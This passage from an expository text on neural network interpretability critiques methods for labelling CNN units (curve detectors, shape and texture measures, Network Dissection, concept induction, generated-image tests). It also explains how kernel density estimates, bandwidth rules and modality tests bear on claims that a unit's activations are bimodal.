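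By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output of 3b:379, one of the best-supported detectors in the literature. The researchers consider the measure conservative, because max pooling gives strong activations even more weight. They attribute the remaining 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the unit by mistake. The attribution drawings give some support to the labelling explanation, but nobody has measured how much of the 45% it covers. The unit is a very reliable curve detector when strongly active but much less so when weakly active.

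### Texture against shape

Curve detectors are only ten units in one layer. Other researchers have tried to estimate how much of a whole layer encodes shape and how much encodes texture. The question matters because earlier work found that networks trained on ImageNet depend heavily on texture. When an image combines the outline of one class with the texture of another, these networks usually assign it to the class that matches the texture.

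In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) repainted photographs of single objects in five different textures. Two versions of the same photograph share a shape, meaning the object's silhouette. Photographs of two different kinds of object share a texture if they were repainted in the same way. If a unit encodes shape, its activations for the two images in a same-shape pair should rise and fall together from pair to pair. Islam and colleagues therefore computed each unit's correlation over same-shape pairs and over same-texture pairs. They summed each kind of correlation across the layer and used a softmax to convert the two totals, along with a baseline score for everything else, into shares of the layer.

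By this measure, the 2,048 units in the last convolutional stage of a ResNet-50 comprised 349 shape units, 692 texture units and 1,007 others. The same architecture trained on repainted images had 536 shape units and 477 texture units. BagNets, which are versions of ResNet-50 with very small receptive fields, had fewer shape units and more texture units. A network that can only use patches 9 pixels wide has little chance to encode the outline of an object, so one would expect a sound measure to show these differences.

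The absolute numbers are much less informative, because the method divides a layer's units among the factors rather than counting units that meet a standard. A softmax gives every factor a share above zero, even if no unit encodes it. On one reading of the formula, where the scores are averages per unit and the baseline is 1, a layer with no correlations would still be assigned 434 shape units and 434 texture units. Islam and colleagues point out that the absolute numbers depend on the baseline and the normalisation, and they recommend the method for comparing networks.

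They also compared their texture estimates with Network Dissection, counting its colour, material and texture detectors together. Network Dissection found 499 such units in the ResNet-50 and 537 in the BagNet with the smallest receptive field, fewer than in the BagNet with the next larger one. The correlation method gave 841 for the smallest-field BagNet and showed no decline. One reason for the difference is that the correlation method treats texture as a pattern painted over an entire photograph, while Network Dissection uses the texture labels in the Broden collection. Islam and colleagues suggest that some of Broden's textures may be too coarse to fit into a 9-pixel patch.

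Broden's texture labels also cover the full image instead of individual pixels, as Zhou and colleagues explain. A unit that responds only to the dark bands in striped images would therefore overlap with just part of each "striped" label. Broden has no category for shapes, so Network Dissection would have to give a curve detector some other label or none.

Strong and weak responses also seem to encode different things. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, isolated the strong responses in each feature map by keeping the values with the largest magnitude, for instance the top 10% of positions, and setting the rest to zero. They then generated images to match the activity of a VGG-16 network. Images that matched only the strong responses kept the overall structure of the scene without the details, while those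 that matched only the weak responses showed local texture.

Li and colleagues also tested networks on images whose shape and texture belong to different classes. When only the strongest 10% or 20% of responses passed to the next layer, AlexNet and VGG-16 chose the shape more often relative to the texture, without any retraining. Their scores matched or exceeded those of the vision transformers in the benchmark. The score is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture, so it can rise simply because the network recognises fewer textures. Another experiment avoids this problem because it measures accuracy. The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on two sets of ten ImageNet classes and tested them on repainted images. Keeping only the strongest 20% of responses in one layer raised accuracy from 49.3% to 55.4% on one set and from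 52.4% to 59.7% on the other.

This fits with 3b:379, whose strong activations also have the clearest connection to a shape. It is a reason to doubt that weak responses are only noise around zero. But the generated images reflect thousands of units together, so they don't show that each unit responds strongly to a shape and weakly to a texture.

### When two image collections give different labels

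A unit's label can come from a coincidence in the images used to choose that label. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, ran Network Dissection twice on the same scene classifier, once with images from ADE20K and once with images from Pascal, both of which are parts of Broden. Of 123 units, 60 received very different labels.

Some of the other differences were harmless, such as "plant" in one collection and "potted plant" in the other. But unit 239 was labeled a pool table detector using ADE20K and a horse detector using Pascal, and unit 384 changed from "washer" to "bicycle". The labels probably differ partly because some objects are more common in one collection than in the other. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20K images, so a unit that responds to dogs has far more chances to be labeled a dog detector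 using Pascal.

The units may also be polysemantic, or they may respond to something simpler that neither collection labels. Washing machines have round doors and bicycles have round wheels, so a unit that responds to large circles could get both labels. This is only a guess about unit 384, but if it is right, naming the unit after either object would be the same mistake as calling 3b:379 a clock detector. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing a collection that resembles the network's training images. This would make the label more relevant to what the network normally processes, but the label would still be limited to the concepts named in the collection.

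### Testing a label on new photographs

A stricter approach is to treat the label as a hypothesis and test it on images that were not used to find it. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, did this for a ResNet-50V2 that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens, streets and highways. They studied the 64 units of its last hidden layer. For each unit, they collected the images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum and those that activated it to at most 20%. They then used concept induction, which searches for a logical description that fits one set of examples and excludes another, to choose a label from about two million Wikipedia categories.

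The label for unit 1 was "cross walk". Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for this term and ran 186 of the results through the network. Unit 1 was active for 165 of them (88.7%). It was also active for 28.9% of the images found by searching for the other units' labels. Many of those showed roads, cars or fire hydrants, so the unit may respond to something in street scenes more generally.

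Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, give the results for all 50 units that any image activated. Here are some of them:

| Unit | Label | Images of the label that activate it | Other images that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | open fireplace, coffee table | 88.5% | 16.4% |
| 1 | cross walk | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| 22 | skyscraper | 99.4% | 54.9% |
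| 43 | central reservation | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| 20 | fire hydrant | 5.7% | 13.2% |
| 60 | paper towels, jar | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The program scores each label by its coverage, the share of the original images that the label correctly sorts into active and inactive. All 50 labels had coverage above 0.96, but only 20 passed the test on new images, which required at least 80% of the images that fit the label to activate the unit. Coverage is a weak test when inactive images far outnumber active ones. With 10 active and 990 inactive images, a label that fits no image has a coverage of 0.99.

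Passing the test doesn't show that a unit has few false alarms, because Dalal and colleagues confirm a label regardless of how often other images activate the unit. For 13 of the 20 confirmed units, more than half of the other images activated the unit. They also tested whether images of the label tend to produce higher activations than other images, and 19 of the 20 units passed. Unit 43 passed easily, although 95.5% of images of its label and 85.0% of other images activate it, which gives an informedness of only about 0.11. Unit 41 has the highest informedness of the 20, at 0.72.

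Some of these false alarms may not be real errors, because images from a search for one label can contain the object named by another. A photograph of a skyscraper, for example, also shows a building. Searches can also return images that don't show the object named by the label. *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports that a search for "edifice" returned pictures of a watch with that name.

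The definition of "active" is also a problem. According to the 2023 and 2026 descriptions of the table, an image activates a unit if it reaches 80% of the unit's maximum. Unit 1 has a maximum of 10.90, so its cut-off would be 8.72. But 91% of a second sample of 47 crosswalk images supposedly reached that level, which is impossible because the sample's mean activation was only 4.17. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) lists many of the same percentages under the heading "above zero", which must be the correct description.

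In the 2024 analysis, the false-alarm rate for the crosswalk label in images from Google fell from 28.2% at a threshold of zero to 6.8% at a fifth of the maximum activation and 1.5% at two fifths. But a threshold of two fifths would miss at least half of the 47 crosswalk images, because their median activation was 4.13 and two fifths of the maximum, 10.90, is 4.36. In photographs from ADE20K, to which the researchers had paid people to add missing labels, the false-alarm rate at this threshold was 9.8%.

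Dalal and colleagues call these rates error margins, and they treat a false-positive rate as a false discovery rate. For unit 62, labeled "buffet", 12.4% of other images produce an activation above a fifth of the maximum. They conclude that when the unit reaches this level, at most about 12.4% of its buffet detections are wrong. If one image in a hundred shows a buffet, about 92% of those detections are wrong, even if the unit detects every buffet.

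Requiring units 22, 54 and 63 to be active together identifies skyscraper images much better than relying on any one of them. Unit 22 is active for 54.9% of images without a skyscraper, unit 54 for 70.4% and unit 63 for 51.6%. All three are active together for 29% of these images, compared with the roughly 20% expected if their errors were independent. They are active together for 95% of the skyscraper images.

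*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) applied the same test to labels from two other sources. Concept induction produced 19 different confirmed labels. The language model GPT-4, working from lists of the objects in each image, produced 14, and CLIP-Dissect, which matches images to words with a model trained on both, produced 5. The low standard for confirmation makes the methods easy to compare, but these counts don't show whether a method found the narrowest correct description of a unit or just a common object that often appears with it.

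### Testing a label on generated images

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the image search with an image generator. The method first excludes units that seem to have no clear function. It divides the 99th percentile of each unit's activations by their median and keeps the unit if the ratio is above 10. An exponential distribution that starts at zero has a ratio of about 6.6, so a unit must have a longer tail than that to pass, but not necessarily a second peak. The ratio is undefined for a unit like AlexNet's fc6.1199, which has a median of zero.

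They then take the 20 images that activate the unit most, crop each to the region with the highest activation and group similar crops together. They use a model that compares images with text to propose two labels for each group, so a unit that responds to two different patterns can have labels for both. To test a label, they generate new images from it and calculate the share that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the original images do, which they call the activation rate.

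The test helped distinguish between two labels for one unit in a ResNet-18. A model had proposed both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" based on the unit's top images. The unit's activation exceeded the threshold for 98% of the generated images of curly coats, but only 26% of those of beards. Even 26% is far above the 1% expected for ordinary images, perhaps because beards and curly coats have a similar texture.

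For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Ji and colleagues' labels had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect and 45% for Network Dissection. But they discard every label with a below-average rate and then recompute the average, which automatically raises it. With rates of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, for example, removing the lowest raises the average from 0.6 to 0.8. Without this verification step, their average is 73%, still higher than the other two methods. The generator must also be able to produce the kind of images the network normally processes. For a network trained on satellite images, the average fell to 75%.

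A high activation rate shows that typical pictures of a pattern activate the unit strongly, but recall on real photographs can be much lower. By definition, only 1% of the original images exceed the threshold, so if 2% of the original images showed curly coats, at least half of the curly-coat images would fall below it. The activation rate also doesn't show what the images above the threshold have in common, since a unit could respond to curly coats, shag carpets and moss and still score 98% for "curly dense coat". To find that out, someone would have to label a random sample of the real images above the threshold, as the researchers did at every level of activation for 3b:379.

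## What makes a distribution bimodal, and how density estimates show it

A density plot needs no labels, unlike the hand-sorting of images for 3b:379. But people who call one bimodal may mean that the curve has two peaks, that the underlying distribution has two modes, or that the data come from two populations. None of these guarantees either of the others.

The distribution behind the plot is the one we would get from an unlimited number of similar images. The area under its density, f(x), between two values is the share of activations that fall between them. A mode is a local peak of f. A bimodal density has two, possibly of different heights, with a valley between them. A plot shows only an estimate of f from a limited sample, so it can have more or fewer peaks than f.

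Populations are a separate matter. If a share p of the images contain a wheel, the activations form a mixture with the density

f(x) = p f₁(x) + (1 − p) f₂(x),

where f₁ is the density for images with a wheel and f₂ the density for the rest. The same formula holds for any division of the images into two groups, even by the day of the week on which someone took them. A distribution can therefore be a mixture without its shape giving any sign of this.

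### How far apart two populations must be

A mixture of two equally large normal populations with the same standard deviation σ has two modes only if the distance D between their means is more than 2σ, a result that goes back to 1904. Otherwise the mixture has one mode, even though each population has its own peak.

Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002), in *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, give a short proof using the fact that a mixture of two normal densities has at most two modes. A normal curve bends downwards, like a dome, within one standard deviation (σ) of its mean, and upwards, like a bowl, further out. Because the mixture is symmetric, its curve is level at the midpoint between the means, which is D/2 from each. If D/2 is more than σ, both curves bend upwards there, so their sum does too, and the midpoint is a dip between two peaks. If D/2 is less than σ, both bend downwards and the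 midpoint is the top of a single peak. The second derivative at the midpoint has the same sign as D²/(4σ²) − 1.

Just above this limit, the valley is barely visible. It is 2.6% lower than the peaks when the means are 2.2 standard deviations apart, and 36% lower when they are about three standard deviations apart.

The means must be further apart when the two populations have unequal shares. For populations with equal spread, Schilling and colleagues' figures work out at 2.44 standard deviations for a 40:60 mixture and 2.72 for a 30:70 mixture. A pattern that occurs in few images therefore has to raise the activation by more to produce a second mode. If the spreads differ somewhat, the rough minimum is the sum of the two standard deviations instead of 2σ.

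### Human height

Statistics textbooks often use human height as an example of a bimodal distribution, since men are on average taller than women. The example owes much to a photograph that Brian Joiner published in 1975, in which Penn State students stand in columns by height and form two clear peaks.

Schilling and colleagues checked this against a US national survey. Men in their twenties had a mean height of 69.3 inches with a standard deviation of 2.92, and women a mean of 64.1 inches with a standard deviation of 2.75. The means are 5.2 inches apart but would have to be about 6.1 inches apart to produce two modes, so the combined curve has a single, rather flat peak. The data still come from two real populations, and a cut-off halfway between the means would correctly classify about 82% of people as men or women.

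Joiner's own students don't meet the requirement either. The men's and women's mean heights were 5.6 inches apart, but two modes would have required about 6.05 inches. Schilling and colleagues think the peaks in such photographs come partly from people who exaggerate their height, since six feet is a suspiciously common answer among male students. Peaks can also appear by chance. On the survey's figures, the six middle columns would each hold between 8.3% and 9.3% of the students, so in a single class two columns that aren't neighbours can easily end up taller than the rest. A photograph from 1914 also seems to show two peaks, although all 175 students in it were men and their heights were measured, not self-reported.

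| Data | Two peaks in the plot | Two modes in the density | Two populations (men and women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National survey, fitted curves | no | no | yes |
| Joiner's photograph | yes | probably not | yes |
| Photograph from 1914 | yes | probably not | no |

### A density estimate by hand

The smooth curve in most density plots is a kernel density estimate (KDE). Silverman (1986), in *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis*, describes it as a sum of bumps, one on each data point. For n activations X₁, …, Xₙ, the height of the curve at x is

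f̂(x) = (1/nh) Σ K((x − Xᵢ)/h).

K is the shape of each bump, usually the standard normal curve, K(u) = 0.399 e^(−u²/2). The bandwidth h sets their width. Dividing by nh makes the total area 1.

Take eight invented pre-activations: 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 7 and 8. To find the height at x = 6 with a bandwidth of 1, we need the distance from 6 to each activation. The 7 is one bandwidth away and contributes 0.242. The 4 and the 8 are two away and contribute 0.054 each, and the 3s contribute 0.004 each. The 1 and the 2s add almost nothing. The sum is about 0.359, and dividing by 8 gives 0.045. With a bandwidth of 2, every distance counts for half as much, the sum rises to 1.221, and dividing by 16 gives 0.076. The same calculation at other points gives these heights:

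| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 1 | 0.124 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.125 | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.081 | 0.080 | 0.037 |
| h = 2 | 0.108 | 0.132 | 0.135 | 0.119 | 0.095 | 0.076 | 0.064 | 0.053 | 0.039 |

With the narrower bumps, the curve peaks near 2.5 and 7.5. With the wider ones, the same data give a single peak between 2 and 3, and the curve only falls after that. Eight points are far too few for a real density estimate, but larger samples have the same problem. Silverman drew 200 points from a density with two modes and plotted estimates of it at three bandwidths. The smallest bandwidth added spurious detail, and the largest hid the second mode.

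### Rules for choosing the bandwidth

Most software chooses the bandwidth automatically. The usual rules are designed to minimise the average squared error of the curve, not to get the number of peaks right. Einbeck and Taylor go through the derivation in *A number–of–modes reference rule for density estimation under multimodality*. For normal bumps, the best bandwidth in large samples is 0.776 R^(−1/5) n^(−1/5), where R is the integral of f″(x)², a measure of how sharply the true density bends. R isn't known in advance, so the simplest rule uses its value for a single normal population with the sample's standard deviation s, which gives h = 1.06 s n^(−1/5).

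Silverman recommended a smaller bandwidth, 0.9 A n^(−1/5), where A is s or the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data) divided by 1.34, whichever is smaller. Scott's rule is closely related, but its definition varies between software packages. R uses 1.06 A n^(−1/5), while the Python library SciPy uses s n^(−1/5), which is its default bandwidth.

These rules can smooth a real second peak away because two separate populations have a large overall standard deviation. If each has a standard deviation of 1 and their means are 4 apart, the standard deviation of an equal mixture is √5, or about 2.24. A rule based on one normal population treats this as the width of a single broad peak and chooses bumps that are too wide for the two narrow ones. The eight activations above have s = 2.49 and an interquartile range of 2.75, so the rules give:

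| Rule | Bandwidth | Peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.06 s n^(−1/5) | 1.74 | one |
| Scott's rule in SciPy | 1.64 | one |
| Silverman's 0.9 A n^(−1/5) | 1.22 | two |
| Einbeck and Taylor's rule for two modes | 1.00 | two |

Einbeck and Taylor multiply the first rule by m^(−4/5), where m is the number of modes the analyst expects. For two modes, the constant falls from 1.06 to 0.61. They warn that this number must come from outside knowledge. An analyst who sees two peaks, sets m to 2, then sees three and sets m to 3 will keep finding more peaks.

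This kind of oversmoothing is less serious with many images, because n^(−1/5) is only 0.1 for 100,000 images. But a few extreme activations can still cause it. Suppose that 10,000 activations include 4,950 around 0 and 4,950 around 4, each group with a standard deviation of 1, and 100 around 200. The extreme values raise s to about 20, and the first rule gives a bandwidth of 3.3, which merges the two large groups into one peak. Silverman's rule gives about 0.43, which keeps them separate. However, it fails for a unit like AlexNet's fc6.1199, where ReLU sets more than three quarters of the activations to zero, because the interquartile range is then zero and so is the bandwidth.

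More elaborate "plug-in" methods estimate the curvature of the density from the data. Jones et al. (1996) recommend one of these as the most reliable overall. But these methods don't settle how many peaks the density has. Ameijeiras–Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez–Casal, in *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass*, discuss a set of 485 Mexican stamps from 1872, printed on papers of different thickness. A rule of thumb gives a bandwidth of 0.0039 and a curve with at most four peaks, while a plug-in rule gives a bandwidth of 0.0012 and a curve with more than seven.

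Any single bandwidth is also a compromise between the crowded and sparse parts of the data. Silverman illustrates this with the lengths of 86 spells of psychiatric treatment, most of them short and a few very long. A bandwidth of 20 days left spurious bumps among the long spells, and increasing it to 60 days still left a slight bump there while making the main peak too wide. Units like 3b:379 also have long tails, so a small bump at high activations may come from only a few images.

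### Density estimates near zero

Activations recorded after ReLU cannot be negative, but a bump centred at 0.5 extends below zero. The estimate therefore puts some probability on impossible values and is too low just above zero. Suppose the true density is exponential with a mean of 10, so it falls steadily from 0.1 at zero. With a bandwidth of 2, a KDE from a large sample has a height of only about 0.043 at zero and peaks near 3. Someone who saw the plot might think the unit's typical activation is 3, when values near zero are the most common.

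Cutting the curve off at zero still leaves it too low near the edge. Silverman suggests reflection as one remedy. For every activation X, we add a mirror image at −X, compute the KDE from all 2n points, double it and keep only the part above zero. The area is then 1 again, and the curve's slope at zero is always 0.

Another option is to estimate the density of the logarithms and convert the result back to the original scale. The conversion divides the density at each value x by x, which produced a large spike near zero in the treatment data. The method also can't handle activations of exactly zero, because zero has no logarithm.

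### Tests for more than one mode

A formal test could replace judging the plot by eye. The best-known tests assume that the density has one mode and reject this if the sample would be too unlikely under that assumption.

Silverman (1981), in *On a Test for Multimodality Based on Kernel Density Estimates*, studied a test based on the critical bandwidth, the smallest bandwidth at which the curve has only one peak. For the eight activations above, it is about 1.58. If a second peak disappears only after a lot of smoothing, it is probably real. To judge whether the critical bandwidth is large enough to reject a single mode, the test compares it with those of new samples drawn from the one-peaked curve. Each new value is a randomly chosen data point plus normal noise with a standard deviation equal to the critical bandwidth, rescaled slightly to restore the original variance. At the 5% level,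 the test rejects a single mode if at least 95% of the new samples have a smaller critical bandwidth than the original sample.

The test requires normal bumps, because widening them never adds a peak to the density estimate. According to *Bump Hunting*, other common shapes don't always have this property. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues explain a more serious problem, which is that when a distribution has unlimited tails, the critical bandwidth depends mainly on the most extreme values in the sample. Hall and York's later version of the test avoids this by counting peaks only within a chosen interval.

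*The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985) describes a test that avoids choosing a bandwidth by using the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of activations at or below each value. If the density has one mode, this curve gets steeper up to the mode and flatter after it. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the sample's cumulative curve and the closest curve of that form. The test compares this dip with those of samples from a uniform distribution, whose flat density is the hardest one-mode case because chance easily produces bumps in it. MIT's *Unimodality and the Dip Statistic* (2015) defines a unimodal distribution as one that can have many identical values only at the mode. A spike at zero with a separate hump further up therefore counts as two modes.

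Silverman's test and the dip test miss many real modes because they rarely reject the hypothesis of one mode. Ameijeiras–Alonso and colleagues drew 500 samples of 50, 200 and 1,000 values from each of ten distributions with one mode. A well-calibrated test at the 5% level should wrongly reject the hypothesis in about 5% of the samples. Silverman's test never did so in more than 0.8%, and the dip test never in more than 1.2%. In samples of 200 from one distribution with two modes, Silverman's test detected the second mode 6.6% of the time and the dip test 23.8%, compared with 60.4% for Hall and York's version of Silverman's test. For another distribution, whose second mode was small, the dip test detected it in none of the samples of 200, and Hall and York's version detected it in all of them.

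Maechler, in *Hartigan's Dip Test Statistic for Unimodality*, gives an example with two groups of 50 values, three standard deviations apart, for which the dip test usually finds nothing significant. Cheng and Hall, in *Calibrating the excess mass and dip tests of modality*, note that such tests can reveal separate populations only if they are far enough apart. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that the distribution has one mode, and no evidence that the values come from one population.

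### Coefficients and mixture fits

The bimodality coefficient is easier to compute, since it needs only the sample size, the skewness (a measure of asymmetry) and the excess kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are compared with a normal distribution). Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013), in *Good things peak in pairs*, give the formula as

BC = (skewness² + 1) / (excess kurtosis + 3(n − 1)² / ((n − 2)(n − 3))).

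A uniform distribution has a bimodality coefficient of 5/9, or about 0.556, and researchers take higher values as a sign of two modes. But skewness alone can raise the coefficient. Pfister and colleagues constructed a skewed sample with one clear peak whose coefficient was above 5/9 and higher than that of a similar sample with two peaks.

This is a serious problem for activations. An exponential distribution has a skewness of 2 and an excess kurtosis of 6, so in a large sample its coefficient is (4 + 1)/(6 + 3), or 5/9. A unit whose activations have a somewhat longer tail can pass as bimodal without having a second peak. The coefficient can also fail to detect two real modes. For two equal normal populations with equal spread, it exceeds 5/9 only when the means are more than about 3.7 standard deviations apart, although the density has two modes once they are more than 2 apart. The coefficient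 also has no standard significance test.

A fourth method fits one normal distribution to the data, then a mixture of two, and chooses the model with the lower Akaike's information criterion (AIC). AIC is 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of fitted parameters and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. One normal has two parameters, and a mixture of two has five: two means, two standard deviations and a mixing proportion. *Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process* (Freeman and Dale, 2012) compared this method with the dip test and the bimodality coefficient in 1,760 simulations. The AIC method classified nearly all the distributions as bimodal.

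Comparing the fit of one normal distribution with that of a mixture of two shows only whether the mixture describes the data better. A mixture usually fits a single skewed peak better too, and it may itself have only one mode, as in the combined heights of men and women. When a unit's activations have a long tail and are measured on thousands of images, the mixture will almost certainly fit better, so a better fit is very weak evidence that the distribution is bimodal.

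The choice of method matters most when screening thousands of variables at once, such as the units of a network. *Comparison of scores for bimodality of gene expression distributions* applied several measures to 22,283 genes in tumours from about 200 patients. The dip test flagged eight genes, while the bimodality index flagged 1,596. The index multiplies the distance between two fitted normals, in standard deviations, by the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the share of the data in one of them. Its usual cut-off of 1.1 corresponds to a distance of 2.2 when the shares are equal. The dip test is cautious, since a test that was wrong 5% of the time would have flagged about 1,100 genes by chance even if every gene had a single mode.

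### Large samples and what to report

With hundreds of thousands of images, even a negligible valley often becomes statistically significant. Suppose two equal populations have means 2.2 standard deviations apart, with a valley 2.6% deep between the peaks. Among 700,000 images, a narrow band of activations around one peak might contain 35,000 images, and an equally wide band in the valley 34,100. Chance typically makes two such counts differ by about 260, so the valley is clearly real. Among 7,000 images from the same distribution, the counts would be 350 and 341, a difference indistinguishable from noise.

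A statistically significant valley can also result from how people recorded the data. Schilling and colleagues calculate that if all men rounded their height up to the next inch and all women rounded theirs down, the combined density would have two modes with a dip of 0.16%. A large enough survey would make that dip significant. Reports of a test result should therefore include the depth of the valley relative to the lower peak, the distance between the peaks in standard deviations, and the share of activations on each side.

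The tests also treat all values as independent. Recording every position of a 14 × 14 map for 10,000 images gives 1.96 million values, but neighbouring positions cover overlapping parts of the same picture. The sample therefore contains much less evidence than 1.96 million independent values would, and a p-value that ignores this will be too low.

Researchers should report the bandwidth and the rule used to choose it, the number of images and activation values, how they summarised the positions in each map, and whether the activations come from before or after ReLU. Redrawing the curve at half and twice the bandwidth also helps, because a peak that appears at only one of the three settings deserves little trust.

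The scale also matters, because a density plot of the logarithms of the activations can have a different number of peaks from a plot of the activations themselves. For example, if the natural logarithms form two equally sized normal populations, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their means are 3 apart, the plot of the logarithms has two clear peaks but the plot of the original activations has only one. A logarithmic vertical axis is safer because it leaves the number of peaks unchanged, and it makes a small peak at high activations much easier to see.

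## The argument from two peaks to a pattern that is present or absent

A second peak that survives changes of bandwidth and a test for more than one mode is still only a fact about a curve. Getting from there to a detector takes an argument with five premises. For the imaginary wheel unit in a classifier of cars and boats, it goes like this:

1. The unit's activations have two modes.
2. Two populations of images produce the two modes.
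3. The populations differ in one visual pattern, the presence of a wheel.
4. The upper mode belongs to the images with the pattern.
5. Later layers use the difference between high and low activations to separate cars from boats.

Therefore, the unit detects wheels for the task.

The density plot is direct evidence only for premise 1. Dividing any set of images at the valley gives two groups, so premise 2 is trivial unless someone can describe the groups without mentioning the unit's activation. Supporting premise 2 therefore requires looking at images from both sides of the valley and checking that the peaks do not come from ReLU or from how the researchers recorded the activations.

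Looking at the images is not enough to establish premise 3, because images with wheels also tend to contain roads and number plates. A good test would compare the unit's activation on a photograph of a car with its activation on the same photograph with the wheels painted out. Premise 4 needs labels for images in both peaks, since a pattern can lower a unit's activation. Premise 5 needs an experiment on the network, such as fixing the unit's value and measuring the class scores. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) found that neither the size nor the selectivity of a unit's activity could fully explain the unit's importance for classification.

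Even if all five premises are true, the unit may be a mediocre detector. If activations for images with and without wheels form two equally large normal populations whose means are 2.2 standard deviations apart, the combined distribution has two peaks. But a threshold halfway between the means misses 14% of the images with wheels and wrongly flags 14% of the others.

### Why two peaks call for an explanation

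The best case for the argument starts from the distribution of activations we would expect by default. For each image, a unit's inputs form a point in a space with one dimension per input. The unit's weights define a direction in that space, and the pre-activation depends only on how far along that direction the point lies. A plot of pre-activations over many images is therefore a one-dimensional projection of a high-dimensional cloud of points.

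Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved that most such projections are approximately normal under suitable conditions. Roughly, the conditions are that most points are about equally far from the centre of the cloud and that most pairs of points lie in nearly perpendicular directions from it. The cloud can be far from normal. Suppose a unit has 1,000 independent inputs, each equally likely to be −1 or +1. Each input's distribution has two sharp peaks, but a randomly weighted sum of all 1,000 is very close to normal. The two peaks appear only in special directions, such as that of a single input. If the distances from the centre vary, the typical projection has longer tails than a normal curve but still only one peak.

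In a wide network before training, the weights are random, so each pre-activation is a sum of many random terms and its distribution is close to normal. That distribution is for one image over many random draws of the weights, whereas a density plot shows many images under one set of weights. Diaconis and Freedman's theorem covers the case in the density plot, because random weights amount to a random direction, but only if the images meet the theorem's conditions.

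A trained unit with two well-separated peaks therefore has an unusual direction, and training is the likely cause. Training changes the weights to reduce classification errors, and one way to do that is to find directions that separate relevant groups of images. The unit is therefore more likely to be a detector than one chosen at random, though this doesn't establish that it responds to wheels.

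The theorem describes most directions, but training searches for particular ones. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026) explains when a search can find structure in noise. If there are far more data points than dimensions, every projection of normally distributed noise looks normal. If the two numbers are comparable, some projections don't look normal, and *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (2026) cites a proof that they can resemble a shape chosen in advance. In the extreme case, a unit with at least as many inputs as there are images can usually produce any list of activations, including one with two clearly separated groups. A unit in AlexNet's fc7 has 4,096 inputs, so the problem is minor with 1.2 million training images but serious with 5,000. Plotting activations for images not used in training avoids it.

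### Searching for directions with two peaks

Statisticians use the same reasoning to explore data. In projection pursuit, which Friedman and Tukey introduced in 1974 in *A Projection Pursuit Algorithm for Exploratory Data Analysis*, a computer searches for directions along which a cloud of points has an interesting shape. The program scores each projection with an index and turns the direction in small steps to raise the score. Friedman and Tukey's index multiplied the overall spread of the projected points by a measure of how closely neighbouring points crowd together, so it favoured dense clumps far apart. Diaconis and Freedman's theorem later gave a general reason to look for shapes far from normal. *Projection pursuit for discrete data* (2008) explains that if nearly all projections of nearly all data sets look alike, the ones that look different are special to the data set.

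Intrator and Cooper (1992) argued in *Objective Function Formulation of the BCM Theory of Visual Cortical Plasticity* that a brain cell could carry out a search of this kind. BCM theory, named after Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro, describes how experience changes the connections to cells in the visual cortex. A cell's activity c is a weighted sum of its inputs. When c is above a threshold, the weights on active inputs grow, and when c is between zero and the threshold, they shrink. In Intrator and Cooper's version, the threshold is the average of c², so it rises when the cell is very active and falls when it is less active. This keeps the weights from growing without limit.

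The rule increases the quantity

E[c³]/3 − (E[c²])²/4,

where E is the average over all inputs. Intrator and Cooper chose it because it rewards distributions with more than one mode. Suppose a cell's activity is a for a share p of the inputs and 0 for the rest. The quantity is then pa³/3 − p²a⁴/4, which is highest when a = 1/p, where it equals 1/(12p²). A cell that responds equally to everything can reach 0.08, one that responds to half the inputs 0.33, and one that responds to a tenth of them 8.3. The rule favours a strong response to one small group and none to the others.

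Photographs did not contain such groups, at least at the level of small patches. Blais, Intrator and colleagues (1998), in *Receptive Field Formation in Natural Scene Environments*, trained model cells with this rule and several similar ones on patches 13 pixels wide from 12 pictures of natural scenes. The cells learned to respond to edges at particular orientations, as many first-layer filters do, but the distribution of their outputs had a single peak at zero and fell off exponentially on both sides. Blais and colleagues report that indices designed to detect clusters never find them in natural scenes. The cells depended on rare, strong responses. With the BCM rule, removing less than half a percent of the patches changed what a cell responded to.

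A learning rule designed to find two peaks produced useful edge detectors whose activations had only one. The curve unit 3b:379, whose positive activations also decay exponentially, is consistent with this result. Blais and colleagues studied single filters, and images might form clearer groups in the deeper layers of a classifier. However, the 15 units that Zimmermann and colleagues sampled at random from GoogLeNet and plotted also had single peaks. The normal baseline makes a unit with two peaks interesting, but it gives no reason to expect two peaks in most detectors.

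### Bands in a network that learned logic

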